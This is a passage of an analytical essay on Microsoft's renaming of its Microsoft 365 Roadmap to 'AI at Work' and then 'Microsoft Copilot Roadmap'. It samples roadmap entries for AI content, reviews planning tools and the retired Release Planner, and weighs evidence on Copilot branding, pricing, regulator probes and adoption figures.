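None of the five entries Endicott chose has Copilot, AI or agent in its title, but he didn't say how many others he passed over. CloudScout's *2026 CW 06 Microsoft 365 Roadmap changes* (2026) counted 30 entries added and 74 changed between 2 and 8 February. If the last week of August was as busy, Endicott picked his five from about a hundred, and most of the others could have been about Copilot.

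Endicott gave no source for his figure of "thousands" of features without AI, and Microsoft doesn't appear to publish a total. Thirty new entries a week would be about 1,560 a year, and entries can stay on the page long after release. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft 365 Roadmap Watch, 23 November 2026* (2026) found that 21 entries had disappeared in a week, most of them Launched features with general availability dates between May 2025 and September 2026. The whole list could therefore hold two or three thousand entries, perhaps 2,000 of them without AI.

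But that estimate includes features Microsoft had already released, and Endicott was writing about plans. Planet's weekly digest, *Microsoft 365 Roadmap Updates* (2026), seems to have had roughly 400 entries dated August or later for the week of 27 August. If those were close to all the plans, "hundreds" would have been accurate.

### How many entries were about AI

Planet's list, which is in order of ID number, also allows a rough count. The table below covers its first 45 entries and the ten entries dated 30 November in the feed that Winpro relays. By that date, the roadmap included business products.

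The narrow test is whether "Copilot", "AI" or "agent" appears in an item's title or product name. The broad test is whether, regardless of the title, the item's description shows AI doing the work, for example by summarising a page of notes.

| Test | Planet, week of 27 August (45 entries) | Winpro, 30 November (10 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: Copilot, AI or agent in the title or product name | 9 (20%) | 4 (40%) |
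| Broad: AI does the work, according to the description | 6 (13%) | 3 (30%) |
| Broad, if software that recognises text, objects or faces counts as AI | 8 (18%) | 5 (50%) |
| Passes at least one of these tests | 11 (24%) | 7 (70%) |

The broad test should find AI features whose titles don't mention AI, but it found none in the August sample unless text recognition counts as AI. It also excluded three entries that had passed the narrow test. One, a report on what organisations owe for pay-as-you-go use of Copilot Chat, is about AI but doesn't use it.

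Some entries are hard to classify:

- **Copying from Copilot.** A new setting lets users choose whether citations come along when they copy one of Copilot's answers. The product is Copilot, but the feature only changes what gets copied. It passes the narrow test and fails the broad one.
- **Project Level Policy Documents.** This Dynamics 365 entry sounds like paperwork. The documents contain the rules that an "Approvals Agent" applies when it reviews time and expense claims, so the entry fails the narrow test and passes the broad one.
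- **Computer vision in Power Automate.** Computer vision has long been a branch of AI, but a customer who reads "AI at Work" in 2026 probably thinks of assistants and agents. Two August entries raise the same question, because they use text recognition to find sensitive information in images.

The August sample probably understates the share of AI entries. Its IDs run from 68688 to 499154, while entries that Microsoft added in April 2026 had IDs around 560000. The sample therefore contains old plans that Microsoft still hadn't finished and lacks newer features. Of its 45 entries, 24 are for Purview, Microsoft's software for protecting data and keeping records for legal cases. Only one Purview entry passes the narrow test, compared with eight (38%) of the other 21. Some features also appear twice, because Microsoft made separate entries for the standard and government clouds.

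The November sample is too small to give a reliable share. Even if the ten entries were a random sample, four matches would be consistent with a true share of about 12% to 74%, at 95% confidence. So the rise from 20% to 40% doesn't show that the list had become more about AI. The products that Microsoft began adding in September don't explain the rise either, since two of the five business entries pass the narrow test, and so do two of the other five.

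A third selection is closer to the August result. On 23 November KBY Technologies listed the 12 delayed features that it thought mattered most to administrators. Two have "Copilot", "AI" or "agent" in their titles. The others include an energy saver for the Edge browser and a Teams workflow for welcoming new team members. Purview accounted for 10 of the 31 delays that week, so this selection of delayed features also leans towards compliance software.

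Endicott was right that much of the list had nothing to do with AI. By the narrow test, most of it probably didn't, since fewer than half the entries pass in each of the three selections, and even among the August entries outside Purview. The broad test leaves more doubt about the November selection, where five of the ten entries pass if recognition software counts as AI.

### What Microsoft displayed above the list

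Microsoft displayed its latest announcements above the searchable list, and these fitted the name much better than the list did. On 14 November it showed 32 announcements, going back to April, and 28 of them (88%) have Copilot, agent or "agentic" in the title. The other four covered a contact-centre product, a set of programming tools called Work IQ APIs, a product called Microsoft Scout and an annual report on trends in work. Nine of the 32 announced that customers could use new models from OpenAI or Anthropic in Copilot. None covered a change like Endicott's inbox rules.

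The summary slide for the August webinar was similar. Of the 20 features on it, at least 17 involved Copilot, agents or AI models. Excel and PowerPoint appeared only because of what Copilot or an agent could do in them. Outlook and Teams didn't appear. The features with no obvious AI were a visual tool for building workflows, software for planning the work of customer service staff, and the tool for working with suppliers.

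Someone who knew the roadmap from the webinar and the top of the page could well have thought "AI at Work" was an accurate name. Of the 32 announcements, 21 predated the renaming, so Microsoft had been promoting mostly AI for months before it put AI in the heading.

The list is still the better test of the name, because people come to the page for it. An administrator who browsed it in August would have seen many Purview entries.

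### Was the list only for people at work?

The entries mostly fit Microsoft's description of them as "commercial features", rather than Office Watch's view that the list was also for consumers and schools.

All 45 entries in the August sample are for the standard cloud that organisations use or for government clouds, and 13 are for government clouds only. Microsoft's guide lists no filter for home users or schools. Many of the features would make little sense at home, such as diagnostic logs for an organisation's printers or a tool that lets support staff sign in to an unattended computer. Both Edge entries are also for organisations, although many people use Edge at home. One brings a writing tool under the data protection terms for commercial customers, and the other shows "enterprise customers" how sensitive their employer considers a PDF.

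Office Watch has a better case with a few entries for familiar programs. One November entry describes a feature that would let PowerPoint users rearrange Presenter view, the screen that shows a speaker's notes. Home subscribers have PowerPoint too and may get the same controls. The entry gives January 2027 for general availability, but home users can't tell from a list of commercial features whether that date applies to them.

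Schools do plan by the roadmap, but none of the 55 entries in the two samples mentions pupils or teachers.

Microsoft's wording may have contributed to the disagreement. In October, Microsoft still promised updates for "applicable subscribers" in the description it supplied to search engines, and that term could include a family with a home subscription. Even so, "at Work" described the list better than "AI" did.

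### The Copilot name

"Microsoft Copilot Roadmap" fits the entries less well than "AI at Work" did, because Copilot is only one of Microsoft's names for AI products. Copilot appears in the title or product name of seven of the 45 August entries (16%) and two of the ten from 30 November. One of the seven is for Security Copilot, an assistant for security staff. Two of the November entries that fit "AI at Work" but not the Copilot name are AI tools in Power Automate, one for building automated tasks and one for testing them.

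The new name suited the announcements. On 3 December Microsoft showed 37 of them under the Copilot heading, and 28 of those (76%) had Copilot in the title.

In the name's defence, Microsoft already used "Copilot" for more than its assistant. Releasebot's *Microsoft Copilot Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's Copilot notes for 17 November, within days of the second renaming. At least three of the nine features in them have no evident AI:

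- Outlook adds a column to show, for example, each message's size when the user sorts by size.
- Administrators can reword part of the notice that tells people Teams is recording or transcribing their call.
- Organisations can share extra details from their staff records across Microsoft 365.

If "Copilot" can cover a column in Outlook, it can cover everything else on the roadmap, and the heading is at least consistent with Microsoft's release notes. But customers would have to know that Microsoft uses the name this broadly to understand the heading, and most people who want to sort their email by size have no reason to think of that as a Copilot feature.

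The November name also dropped "at Work", the more accurate half of the old name. Microsoft kept the note about "commercial features" and the line about innovations "built for work" on the page. But Microsoft also sells Copilot to individuals, and the menu on the same page had separate links to Copilot for individuals, for business and for enterprise. A home user who pays for Copilot could reasonably expect the Microsoft Copilot Roadmap to cover their version.

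## What the changes meant for people who plan by the roadmap

Microsoft 365 administrators had to explain the new name to colleagues and skip more entries in the longer list. People who planned for Dynamics 365 and Power Platform lost the site they had been using, a loss that didn't depend on what Microsoft called the replacement.

### The cost of the new name

*Microsoft's latest AI rebrand beats its own history of terrible rebrands* (Parmar, 2026) opened with the difficulty of finding the renamed page through a search engine. This was a small problem for people who already used the page, because their bookmarks still worked. The new name caused them more trouble in their own paperwork.

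In the renaming notice, Microsoft wrote that existing planning and tracking workflows "can continue without modification", but it also recommended updating documents, bookmarks and training materials. The two statements are compatible. Links in old manuals still open the right page, but a new employee who reads "check the Microsoft 365 Roadmap" and arrives at a page headed "AI at Work" has to work out that they are the same thing. Someone has to correct the manual to prevent this confusion, which would not have been necessary if Microsoft had only added products to the list.

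Each correction probably takes only minutes, but organisations that made the corrections promptly had to make them again in November. By then "AI at Work" had also appeared in less visible places, such as the short link to the roadmap that Office Watch gave its readers. Organisations whose manuals said "Microsoft's roadmap" and gave the original link had nothing to update either time.

"No immediate action" is a poor guide to how much a change will affect users. Microsoft used the same words in its July notice telling Copilot Studio users that their custom release plans were ending.

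### Following only Outlook and Teams

The longer list would have been a nuisance even if Microsoft had kept the old name. It is hard to tell how much longer the list became, because Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a count from before and after it added the business products. Those products made up half of the ten entries in the feed for 30 November, which is a lot of extra reading for someone who goes through the whole feed to find news about Outlook.

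An administrator who looks after only Outlook and Teams at a company in the Worldwide cloud can start with the Products filter. The roadmap shows every entry tagged with any of the selected products, so selecting these two removes Dynamics 365, Power Platform and everything else.

The filter finds only the entries that Microsoft has tagged with the chosen product. Microsoft's Planner entry (2026) for "Planner Agent chat" lists "Teams and Surface Devices" among its platforms but doesn't list Teams among its products, so an administrator who manages the company's Teams devices and filters for Teams would miss it. Microsoft also first tagged this entry only as Planner and later added Copilot, so a person filtering for Copilot in April would not have found it.

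Next, the administrator can use the Status filter to hide Launched entries, some of which stay on the page for more than a year. However, this can hide an entry just when it becomes interesting. By 29 June Microsoft had marked the Planner entry as Launched, so the filter would have hidden it, even though its release phase was Preview and Microsoft's own rule is that a preview stays In development. Cancelled features would also disappear from view. An administrator waiting for the wizard that helps frontline workers set up Teams would have seen it disappear in July without explanation.

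Choosing Worldwide under Cloud instance removes features meant only for government customers. The filter can't show whether the company has a licence for a feature or whether the feature has reached the company's tenant. The administrator still needs Message Center for that.

The administrator doesn't have to make these choices again on every visit. According to Microsoft's guide, the page's web address contains the current filter selections, so the administrator can bookmark the filtered view or send it to a colleague, as Office Watch recommends.

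A bookmark shows only the current list, though, and planners often need to know what has changed. CloudScout's *2026 CW 03 Microsoft 365 Roadmap changes* (2026) recorded that the date for Outlook's support for importing data files had moved from November 2025 to June 2026. Someone who opened a bookmark after that change would have seen only the June date. The roadmap's "New or updated" filter finds entries that Microsoft added or modified in the past week or month, but it doesn't show what was modified.

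An RSS feed should help here, but Microsoft's instructions conflict. In its August blog post, Microsoft advised customers to follow filtered views by RSS and referred them to the guide to learn how. The guide describes only two kinds of feed, one for the whole roadmap and one for a single feature. Office Watch also tells readers to subscribe to a filtered view. If the guide is complete, that isn't possible, and the administrator would have to choose between a feed that includes every Dynamics 365 update and separate feeds for individual features, which wouldn't show features added to the roadmap later. One workaround is to subscribe to the full feed and set the RSS reader to keep only items with "Outlook" or "Teams" in the title, since many titles begin with the product's name.

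The last tool is the CSV file, a plain table that opens in Excel. Microsoft says users can export either the full roadmap or a filtered view. An administrator who saves an export every month can match the rows by ID and see which dates have moved, which features are new and which have gone. They can also add their own columns, such as who will warn the help desk. But someone has to make the export each time, and a change that Microsoft reverses between two exports won't show up in either. A monthly export could easily have missed the four-day change to the status of the muted-chats feature in October. A missing row, like a missing entry on the page, can also have more than one explanation.

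So one filter removes most of the extra reading that the business products created for this administrator. The remaining problems are inconsistent tags, dates that change without a visible history, and entries that disappear. All three are faults of the roadmap itself, and an administrator would have run into them before August.

Niiranen called the page "a painful user experience" for anyone who wants to get past the autoplaying marketing videos to the list. This problem doesn't depend on the page's name either, since Microsoft could have moved the list to the top under any of the three names.

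### What the MCP server adds

With the MCP server, administrators can ask an AI assistant about the roadmap instead of using the page. The server accepts the same kinds of filters as the page, plus date ranges, and the assistant can then use the results in other tasks. For example, Microsoft suggests asking it to write an email that asks a compliance team to review the Purview features that are rolling out.

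The assistant makes two kinds of request. One fetches a list of up to 50 entries with shortened descriptions, and the other fetches the full details of one entry by its ID. A list of 2,000 entries would therefore take 40 requests. That matters less to someone who wants only the Outlook and Teams entries, but if the assistant stops after the first 50 matches, its list will look complete even though entries are missing.

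The server matches search words only against entry titles. A search for "transfer" would miss the Outlook entry "Change the organizer of a meeting", even though the feature is for transferring meetings. A good assistant may try other words, or fetch and read all the Outlook entries, but the user can't assume that it has, so an answer of "nothing planned" needs the most careful checking.

Microsoft also warns that an assistant may not use the server unless the question clearly concerns the roadmap. It advises users to name the roadmap in their question and offers a standing instruction they can give the assistant. A version of that advice from before the August renaming used the name "Microsoft 365 Roadmap", so some organisations probably had the old name in their AI tools' instructions as well as their manuals. An assistant would most likely understand either name.

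Setting up the server is easy for a programmer but harder for others. Most of the programs in Microsoft's instructions are tools for writing code, such as Visual Studio Code, and several require the user to edit a configuration file. The server also holds only public information, so it has the same estimated dates as the roadmap page and nothing about a particular tenant. ERP Today describes a second server, Microsoft MCP for Enterprise, that lets AI tools read an organisation's own Message Center posts and service health reports. This second server is more useful to an administrator who wants to know when a feature will reach their own users.

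### What Release Planner users lost

Microsoft published release plans for its business products because customers had asked for advance warning. *The last release wave* (Niiranen, 2026) traces the plans to 2018, when Microsoft was moving these products to a single, constantly updated version. Companies that ran their sales or accounts on heavily customised systems worried that an unexpected change could disrupt daily business. Microsoft responded with documents of more than 200 pages describing upcoming changes. It later put the plans on its documentation site, and then built Release Planner to make them easier to use.

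By July 2022, according to slides by Microsoft (2022), people could search Release Planner by keyword, filter and sort by several criteria, and see every change to a feature's delivery dates. They could also make their own plan and share it from Microsoft's site. In a March 2026 notice reproduced by CloudScout, Microsoft was still telling customers they could use Release Planner to "personalize, filter, sort, and collaborate". Five months later, it announced that the site would close.

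The plans also contained information that has no field of its own in a roadmap entry. Microsoft's release plan for a Dataverse improvement due in June 2026 has sections for business value and details. Under "Enabled for", it lists the groups who will get the feature and states that they will get it "automatically", so an administrator can tell that nobody needs to switch it on. In the roadmap's data, the Planner entry has a one-sentence description and an empty field for a link to more information.

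| What customers had before | What the roadmap offers |
|---|---|
| A personal plan that they could save and share | No saved views, but a filtered address that they can bookmark and share |
| A record of changes to a feature's dates | The date of the last change, without the earlier values |
| A list of removed features, with reasons | Removal from the page, or the label Cancelled |
| "Enabled for", business value and feature details | One description, which may or may not cover these |
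| Data on all active plans for use in other software | The MCP server and CSV export |
| Plans for six months, published together | Entries published one at a time, with a status up to full release |

The list of removed features may be the hardest of these to replace. In Microsoft's change history for a 2025 release plan, a planned feature that would let a sales agent reply to emails using a company's own knowledge sources is marked "Deprioritized and will not be delivered," while another feature is marked as moved to a future wave. A company waiting for the first could look for another product, and one waiting for the second could decide to hold on. If Microsoft simply takes an entry off the roadmap, companies can't tell whether the feature has been cancelled or postponed.

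Niiranen called the roadmap page "a clear step back" from Release Planner. He has high standards, but he isn't nostalgic for Release Planner, since he built his own alternative while it was still running. He also credited Microsoft's MCP server, which he said had "genuinely managed to improve transparency". Other software could already access Release Planner's data, as the 2022 slides confirm, but Niiranen said Microsoft had not advertised this as clearly.

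Niiranen's *AI at Work Roadmap Explorer* shows what the server makes possible and what Microsoft's page lacks. According to Microsoft's guide, the page's Products filter is one long alphabetical list, so a Dynamics 365 consultant would have to pick out each relevant product. The Explorer has a switch that selects the business applications in one step. Niiranen could restore Release Planner's grouping because the data includes product names, but he can't restore information that Microsoft no longer publishes. The Explorer also warns users that an entry doesn't confirm that a feature is switched on or licensed in their tenant.

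Microsoft also left its older plans on its documentation site. This is reasonable for features that had already been released, but anyone tracing a product's history now has to look in two places.

The new name caused none of these losses. Users of Copilot Studio and the Sales, Finance and Service agents lost their custom plans in July, when the page was still called the Microsoft 365 Roadmap.

The end of the release waves also removed a regular date for reviewing Microsoft's plans. In March 2026 Microsoft had published its plans for April to September together, so a company could review half a year of changes in one meeting. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's products for customers, wrote that organisations "must now monitor changes continually rather than semiannually". ERP Today made a similar point and added that companies would have to find staff for the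 reviews. Customers should hear about most features sooner, which helps companies that adopt them quickly. But companies that change their accounting systems as rarely as they can will get more notices to read and have little use for most of them.

Microsoft's monthly webinars have not yet made up for the loss of the twice-yearly launch events. Niiranen had attended a couple by early October and found "Copilot and more Copilot", with nothing directly about applications such as customer databases. Viewers also had to register with a portal before registering for a session, and the recordings were not conveniently available on YouTube.

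## Does the renaming show Microsoft pushing AI too hard?

People who say Microsoft pushes AI too hard may mean that it puts AI names on things that aren't AI, that it gives AI to customers who didn't choose it, or that it promotes AI more than demand warrants. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true when the others are false. For example, a company could give its products misleading names even if customers love its assistant, or install an accurately named assistant on the computers of people who didn't ask for it.

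### From Office to Copilot

In Windows Central, Endicott presented the roadmap's new name as the latest in a long history of bad branding. He could accept Microsoft replacing the Office name with Microsoft 365, but objected to what he described as a 2025 decision to rebrand Microsoft 365 as "Microsoft 365 Copilot". He was wrong about that rebrand, because in January 2025 Microsoft renamed an app and the subscription suite kept its name.

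People use the app to find and open their Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, and its name has changed more often than the suite's.

| When | What Microsoft renamed | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Subscription plans for homes and small businesses | Office 365 | Microsoft 365 |
| From late 2022 | The hub app and its website | Office | Microsoft 365 |
| January 2025 | The hub app again | Microsoft 365 | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
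| September 2026 | The hub app and the separate Copilot app for consumers, which Microsoft merged | Microsoft 365 Copilot; Copilot | Copilot |

Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams kept their names throughout.

Like Endicott, MSPoweruser's *Microsoft 365 Office Copilot rebranding proves that Redmond is pushing too hard* confused the app with the suite. It reported that the whole suite had become "Microsoft 365 Office Copilot", which was not the new name of either. But it described the product as a one-stop hub for finding and editing files, which fits only the app. Microsoft's accounts also show that the suite survived. When Microsoft (2026) reported its results on 29 July, it counted paid Microsoft 365 seats separately from paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats, and had about fifteen times as many of the former.

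Microsoft's product names had made the mistake easy. Since 2023 it had used "Microsoft 365 Copilot" for the AI licence that companies buy on top of the suite, at a list price of $30 per user per month. It then gave the hub app the same name, even though employees could open the app without that licence.

The corrected history is milder than Endicott's, but it still supports part of his complaint. Microsoft had added an AI chat tool to the hub, but MSPoweruser found almost nothing else new there. Someone who opened the app to find a spreadsheet was still using a file browser, even though its name now referred to AI.

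The merger of September 2026 is harder to criticise on these grounds. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'*, reported that Microsoft was combining the two apps into one with tabs for different AI-assisted modes. She compared it to recent apps from OpenAI and Anthropic and said Microsoft wanted to keep customers from switching to other tools. Rubino (2026), in *Microsoft just rethought its entire AI strategy*, called the move a "strategic reset". An AI name is fair for an app used to chat with an AI and hand it work, and customers now have one Copilot app to understand instead of two.

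But Microsoft also put its older software inside the new app. It once sold Copilot as an addition to Office, but on 28 October Nadella told investors that Copilot "comes with all of Office built in" (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

In a less noticed change in September, Microsoft reorganised the segments in which it reports revenue and gave one of them an AI name, "Agents and Infra". According to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, the press release for its October results, that segment brought in $76.8 billion of the quarter's $92.3 billion, or 83%. It includes business and home subscriptions to Microsoft 365, whether or not the customer uses Copilot, and the cloud business that contains Dynamics 365. In July the subscriptions were still in a segment called "Productivity and Business Processes", a name that described them better.

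Chief financial officer Amy Hood defended the new segments on the October call by saying that Microsoft's products are "far more integrated than they were before". That is a reason to report them together, just as the wider range of products was a reason for a single roadmap, but Microsoft didn't need to put AI in either title. Investors can at least see growth rates for the main parts of the segment, so those who read past the heading lose little information.

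### Copilot for people who didn't ask for it

The best-documented complaints come from home subscribers. In January 2025 Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family plans in the United States and raised the price of each by $3 a month. It pointed out that this was the first increase despite years of added features. Existing subscribers who didn't want Copilot could move to a "Classic" plan at the old price. Regulators in three other countries have since questioned how Microsoft handled similar changes there.

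Microsoft made the change in Australia first, in October 2024, when it raised the yearly price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159. A year later the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued, alleging that Microsoft had told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel, and had revealed the Classic plan, which came without AI, only to those who began to cancel. In November 2025 Microsoft apologised to Australian subscribers, accepted that it could have been clearer about the Classic plan, and offered refunds to people who switched to it. In apologising, Microsoft came close to conceding that some customers had paid for Copilot without knowing they could refuse it.

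In June 2026 Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into unfair commercial practices. Clubic's *Microsoft sous enquête en Italie pour avoir augmenté le prix* (2026) reported that it concerned the price rise and the unobtrusive addition of Copilot and Designer, Microsoft's AI image tool. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened its own investigation on 29 July. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, it is examining whether Microsoft obscured the cheaper Classic plan. The News International's *UK regulator probes Microsoft over copilot pricing* (2026) adds that some personal and family customers may have paid more than they needed to. An investigation is not a finding against Microsoft, but the British suspicion closely resembles the Australian one. Both cases concern what Microsoft told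 its customers rather than the quality of Copilot.

The higher price helped Microsoft's revenue from home subscriptions grow 24% in the quarter to June 2026, compared with a year earlier. Growth slowed to 17% in the following quarter, as the price rise began to drop out of the comparison. These figures don't show whether households think Copilot is worth paying for, because they include both subscribers who wanted Copilot and subscribers who stayed because they had never heard of the Classic plan.

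Business customers have had more control, though often they could only opt out. In September 2025 Microsoft announced that it would automatically install the Microsoft 365 Copilot app on Windows computers that already had its desktop Office programs, except in the European Economic Area. Administrators could opt out for their whole organisation. The app didn't come with a paid Copilot licence, so customers faced no new fee.

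Microsoft has since chosen a similar default for spending. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that usage-based billing would be on by default from 1 December 2026 for eligible services under Microsoft 365 Copilot Business, the licence for organisations with up to 300 seats. Customers pay for some AI work by the amount they use, on top of the subscription. The default limit is 4,000 credits per user per month, and the firms that resell and manage the licences can set it to zero. These customers chose Copilot but not necessarily usage-based billing, and a small company that overlooks the setting could be charged for use up to the default limit.

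Microsoft has also retreated when customers and experts objected. In May 2024 it announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent snapshots of the screen so that users can search for things they saw earlier. Microsoft planned to turn Recall on by default, but made it opt-in after security researchers showed that an intruder could read the snapshots too easily. It then pulled Recall from the June launch of the computers designed to run it, and released the feature in April 2025. The episode reflects badly on the original plan, but it also counts against the idea that Microsoft ignores all resistance.

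In the Australian and Recall cases, Microsoft changed its approach only after a regulator or outside experts intervened. This fairly strongly supports the claim that Microsoft gives AI to people who didn't choose it. The support is weaker for large employers, which negotiate their contracts and can still buy the suite without Copilot.

### How many customers pay for Copilot

Microsoft first published a total for paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats, each a licence for one user, in January 2026. The natural comparison is with all paid Microsoft 365 seats sold to organisations.

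| Reported in | Paid Copilot seats | Paid commercial Microsoft 365 seats | Share with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | Over 450 million | About 3.3% |
| April 2026 | 20 million | Over 450 million | About 4.4% |
| July 2026 | Over 30 million | Over 450 million | About 6.7% |
| October 2026 | No new total | About 470 million | At least 6.4%, if Copilot seats did not fall |

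The January share comes from Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (2026). The October figure of 470 million seats comes from *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026). It fits Microsoft's own statements, because the company had reported 446 million seats a year earlier and growth of 5% would make that about 468 million. The October share is lower than July's only because it is the July count of Copilot seats divided by a larger total. If Microsoft added another ten million Copilot seats between July and September, as it had in the previous three months, the share would be about 8.5%.

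A sceptic can point out that Copilot had been on sale to large companies for almost three years by October, and about 14 in 15 commercial seats still seemed to be without it. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft: Expect Capacity Constraints, CapEx Acceleration to Continue*, also reported that many customers were getting discounts of 20 to 40%, which would cut the price of the $30 licence to $18–24. Microsoft also sells Copilot inside E7, a $99 bundle with security software and tools for managing agents, and customers had bought "millions" of E7 seats by July. If Microsoft counts those seats in its Copilot total, some of the growth came from companies that may have wanted the rest of the bundle more.

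The share may also be low because commercial seats include those of frontline workers, such as shop and warehouse staff. Hood said that most of the recent growth in seats came from these workers and from small and medium businesses. Few employers would pay $30 a month for an AI assistant for someone who rarely opens a document, so the share is probably higher than 7% among people who spend their day in Word and Outlook. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*, also noted that the January figure for paid Copilot seats excluded home subscribers and people who use the basic Copilot Chat without a paid licence.

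Copilot's growth is the best evidence on Microsoft's side. Paid Copilot seats doubled in six months, while commercial Microsoft 365 seats grew by 5 or 6% in a year. Large buyers include NHS England, which is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff; HSBC, which committed to 200,000 seats; and Volkswagen, which announced plans in October for more than 330,000 employees. Purchases of that size are deliberate, not the result of an overlooked setting. Law (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats*, called the July results Microsoft's clearest answer so far to whether people pay for and use its AI.

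Copilot's growth undermines Office Watch's view that Microsoft renamed the roadmap because of slow uptake. Uptake was slow in January, but by late August Microsoft had just reported its fastest growth of the year in Copilot seats.

Microsoft did not update the seat count in October after publishing it for three quarters, which raises the suspicion that growth has slowed. Hood did say that growth in Copilot revenue had accelerated, but her figure can't replace the seat count because it combined Microsoft 365 with GitHub Copilot, a tool for programmers, and with security products.

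Hood also said that sales of E3, a standard business plan, and of standalone products had been weaker than expected, which had held back seat growth. She said Microsoft was still adjusting how it sells to "balance" those products with E7, Copilot and usage-based services. She didn't say that the attention to AI had caused the weakness, but if it did, Microsoft was promoting AI too hard even by its own commercial standards.

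### How much people use it

Seat counts measure how many licences employers buy, but an employee with a licence may never open Copilot. Most usage figures come from Microsoft and are hard to interpret. Nadella said in July that average weekly engagement with Copilot was "on par with Outlook and Teams". In October he said that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. He did not give the number of users or define what counts as one. After a fivefold rise from a small base, most licence holders could still be using Copilot rarely, and the engagement comparison may cover only people who use it.

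A leaked memo gives a very different impression. *Azure Tops $100B, Copilot Paid Seats Jump to 30M*, an article about the July results, attributes the memo to Microsoft executive vice president Jacob Andreou and says the news site The Decoder first reported it on 3 July. According to the article, fewer than 4.5% of Microsoft's 450 million commercial customers paid for Copilot at the time, and only 20 to 30% of those used it in a given week. The first figure matches the 20 million seats Microsoft reported in April. If the second is right, four to six million people used their paid licence weekly, or about 1% of the commercial base.

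This is a second-hand account, and it doesn't explain how Microsoft counted a weekly user, so it deserves less confidence than the seat totals. It also covers the period before the spring quarter's ten million seats appeared in the results. But an internal memo, unlike an earnings call, isn't meant to impress investors.

Both accounts may be accurate. Nadella also said that some customers now reach "high usage" within days of starting, while earlier customers needed months. Microsoft defines high usage as more than 80% of a customer's users being active each month. A company that bought Copilot in 2024 and never trained its staff could have many idle licences, while one that bought it in 2026 could be using nearly all of them. Average usage across both would look low even if the newer product were popular.

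Nadella said in July that user satisfaction scores had doubled over the past three quarters, which suggests that Copilot improved a great deal. On a scale from zero to a fixed maximum, a score that doubles must have started at or below the halfway point. The low scores therefore date from the autumn of 2025, after Microsoft had named its hub app after Copilot, raised prices for households and announced the automatic installations. Nadella didn't describe the scale, and the scores may cover only business users, but they support the view that Microsoft promoted Copilot widely before it was good enough.

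Some shareholders have alleged in court that Microsoft's leaders routinely praised the success of its AI products while the company fell behind other developers, according to Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*. The allegation is untested and concerns what Microsoft told investors, so it adds little to the evidence about what customers want.

The strongest sign of demand may be the number of customers who pay by use. Nadella said this number grew by more than 75% in the quarter to September. A company pays for a licence even if nobody uses it, but it incurs usage charges only when someone gives the software work to do. The figure will be harder to interpret from December, when Microsoft turns on usage-based billing by default for smaller customers, because some of them will start paying without having decided to.

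Even on the most favourable reading, these numbers justify only some of what Microsoft has done. If millions of employees are coming to rely on Copilot, Microsoft has good reason to advertise it and build its main conference around it, but not to hide a cheaper plan from households or put a setting for breakout rooms under an AI heading.

### Could broad labels inflate the figures?

Endicott speculates that broad AI labels would raise Microsoft's measures of AI use. This is more plausible for the merged app than for the roadmap, because someone who opens Copilot only to edit a Word document could count as a daily Copilot user, depending on how Microsoft defines the term.

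There is no evidence that Microsoft counts users this way, and the merged app can't explain the growth Microsoft has reported so far. Microsoft showed the app on 25 September, and the quarter in which daily users rose by nearly 50% ended five days later. The hub app's renaming can't easily explain the fivefold rise over the year either, because it happened in January 2025, well before that year began. The merged app couldn't make much difference until the results for the last three months of 2026. Readers of those results would need to know whether "Copilot users" includes people who never ask Copilot to do anything.

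The "Agents and Infra" segment comes closest to what Endicott had in mind, although it measures revenue rather than use. A headline saying that revenue from agents and infrastructure grew by 25% would credit AI with revenue from some ordinary email subscriptions. Careful readers can avoid that error because Microsoft's release lists the growth of Microsoft 365 separately.

### What the roadmap adds

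The roadmap's name is mainly relevant to the claim about labels. It is a useful example because anyone could compare it with the public list below it, and most entries in the August sample had no visible connection with AI. Few cases of AI branding are so easy to check. But it is a minor example, because the page's readers were mostly professionals who already knew what it contained. The hub app and the revenue segment also have AI names, and they reach many more people or involve far more money.

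The renaming is also not fully independent of the other examples. If Microsoft decided once to present all its workplace software as AI, the roadmap, the webinar, the blog and the revenue segment may all follow from that decision. Counting each as a new sign of desperation would then count one decision several times. The second renaming fits the same pattern, since Microsoft again chose an AI name over a neutral one.

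The renaming adds almost nothing to the evidence on the other two claims. It might have been evidence about demand if Copilot had been selling badly at the time, but apparently it was not. The Classic plan, the default settings and the seat figures support nearly the same judgement of Microsoft without the renaming.
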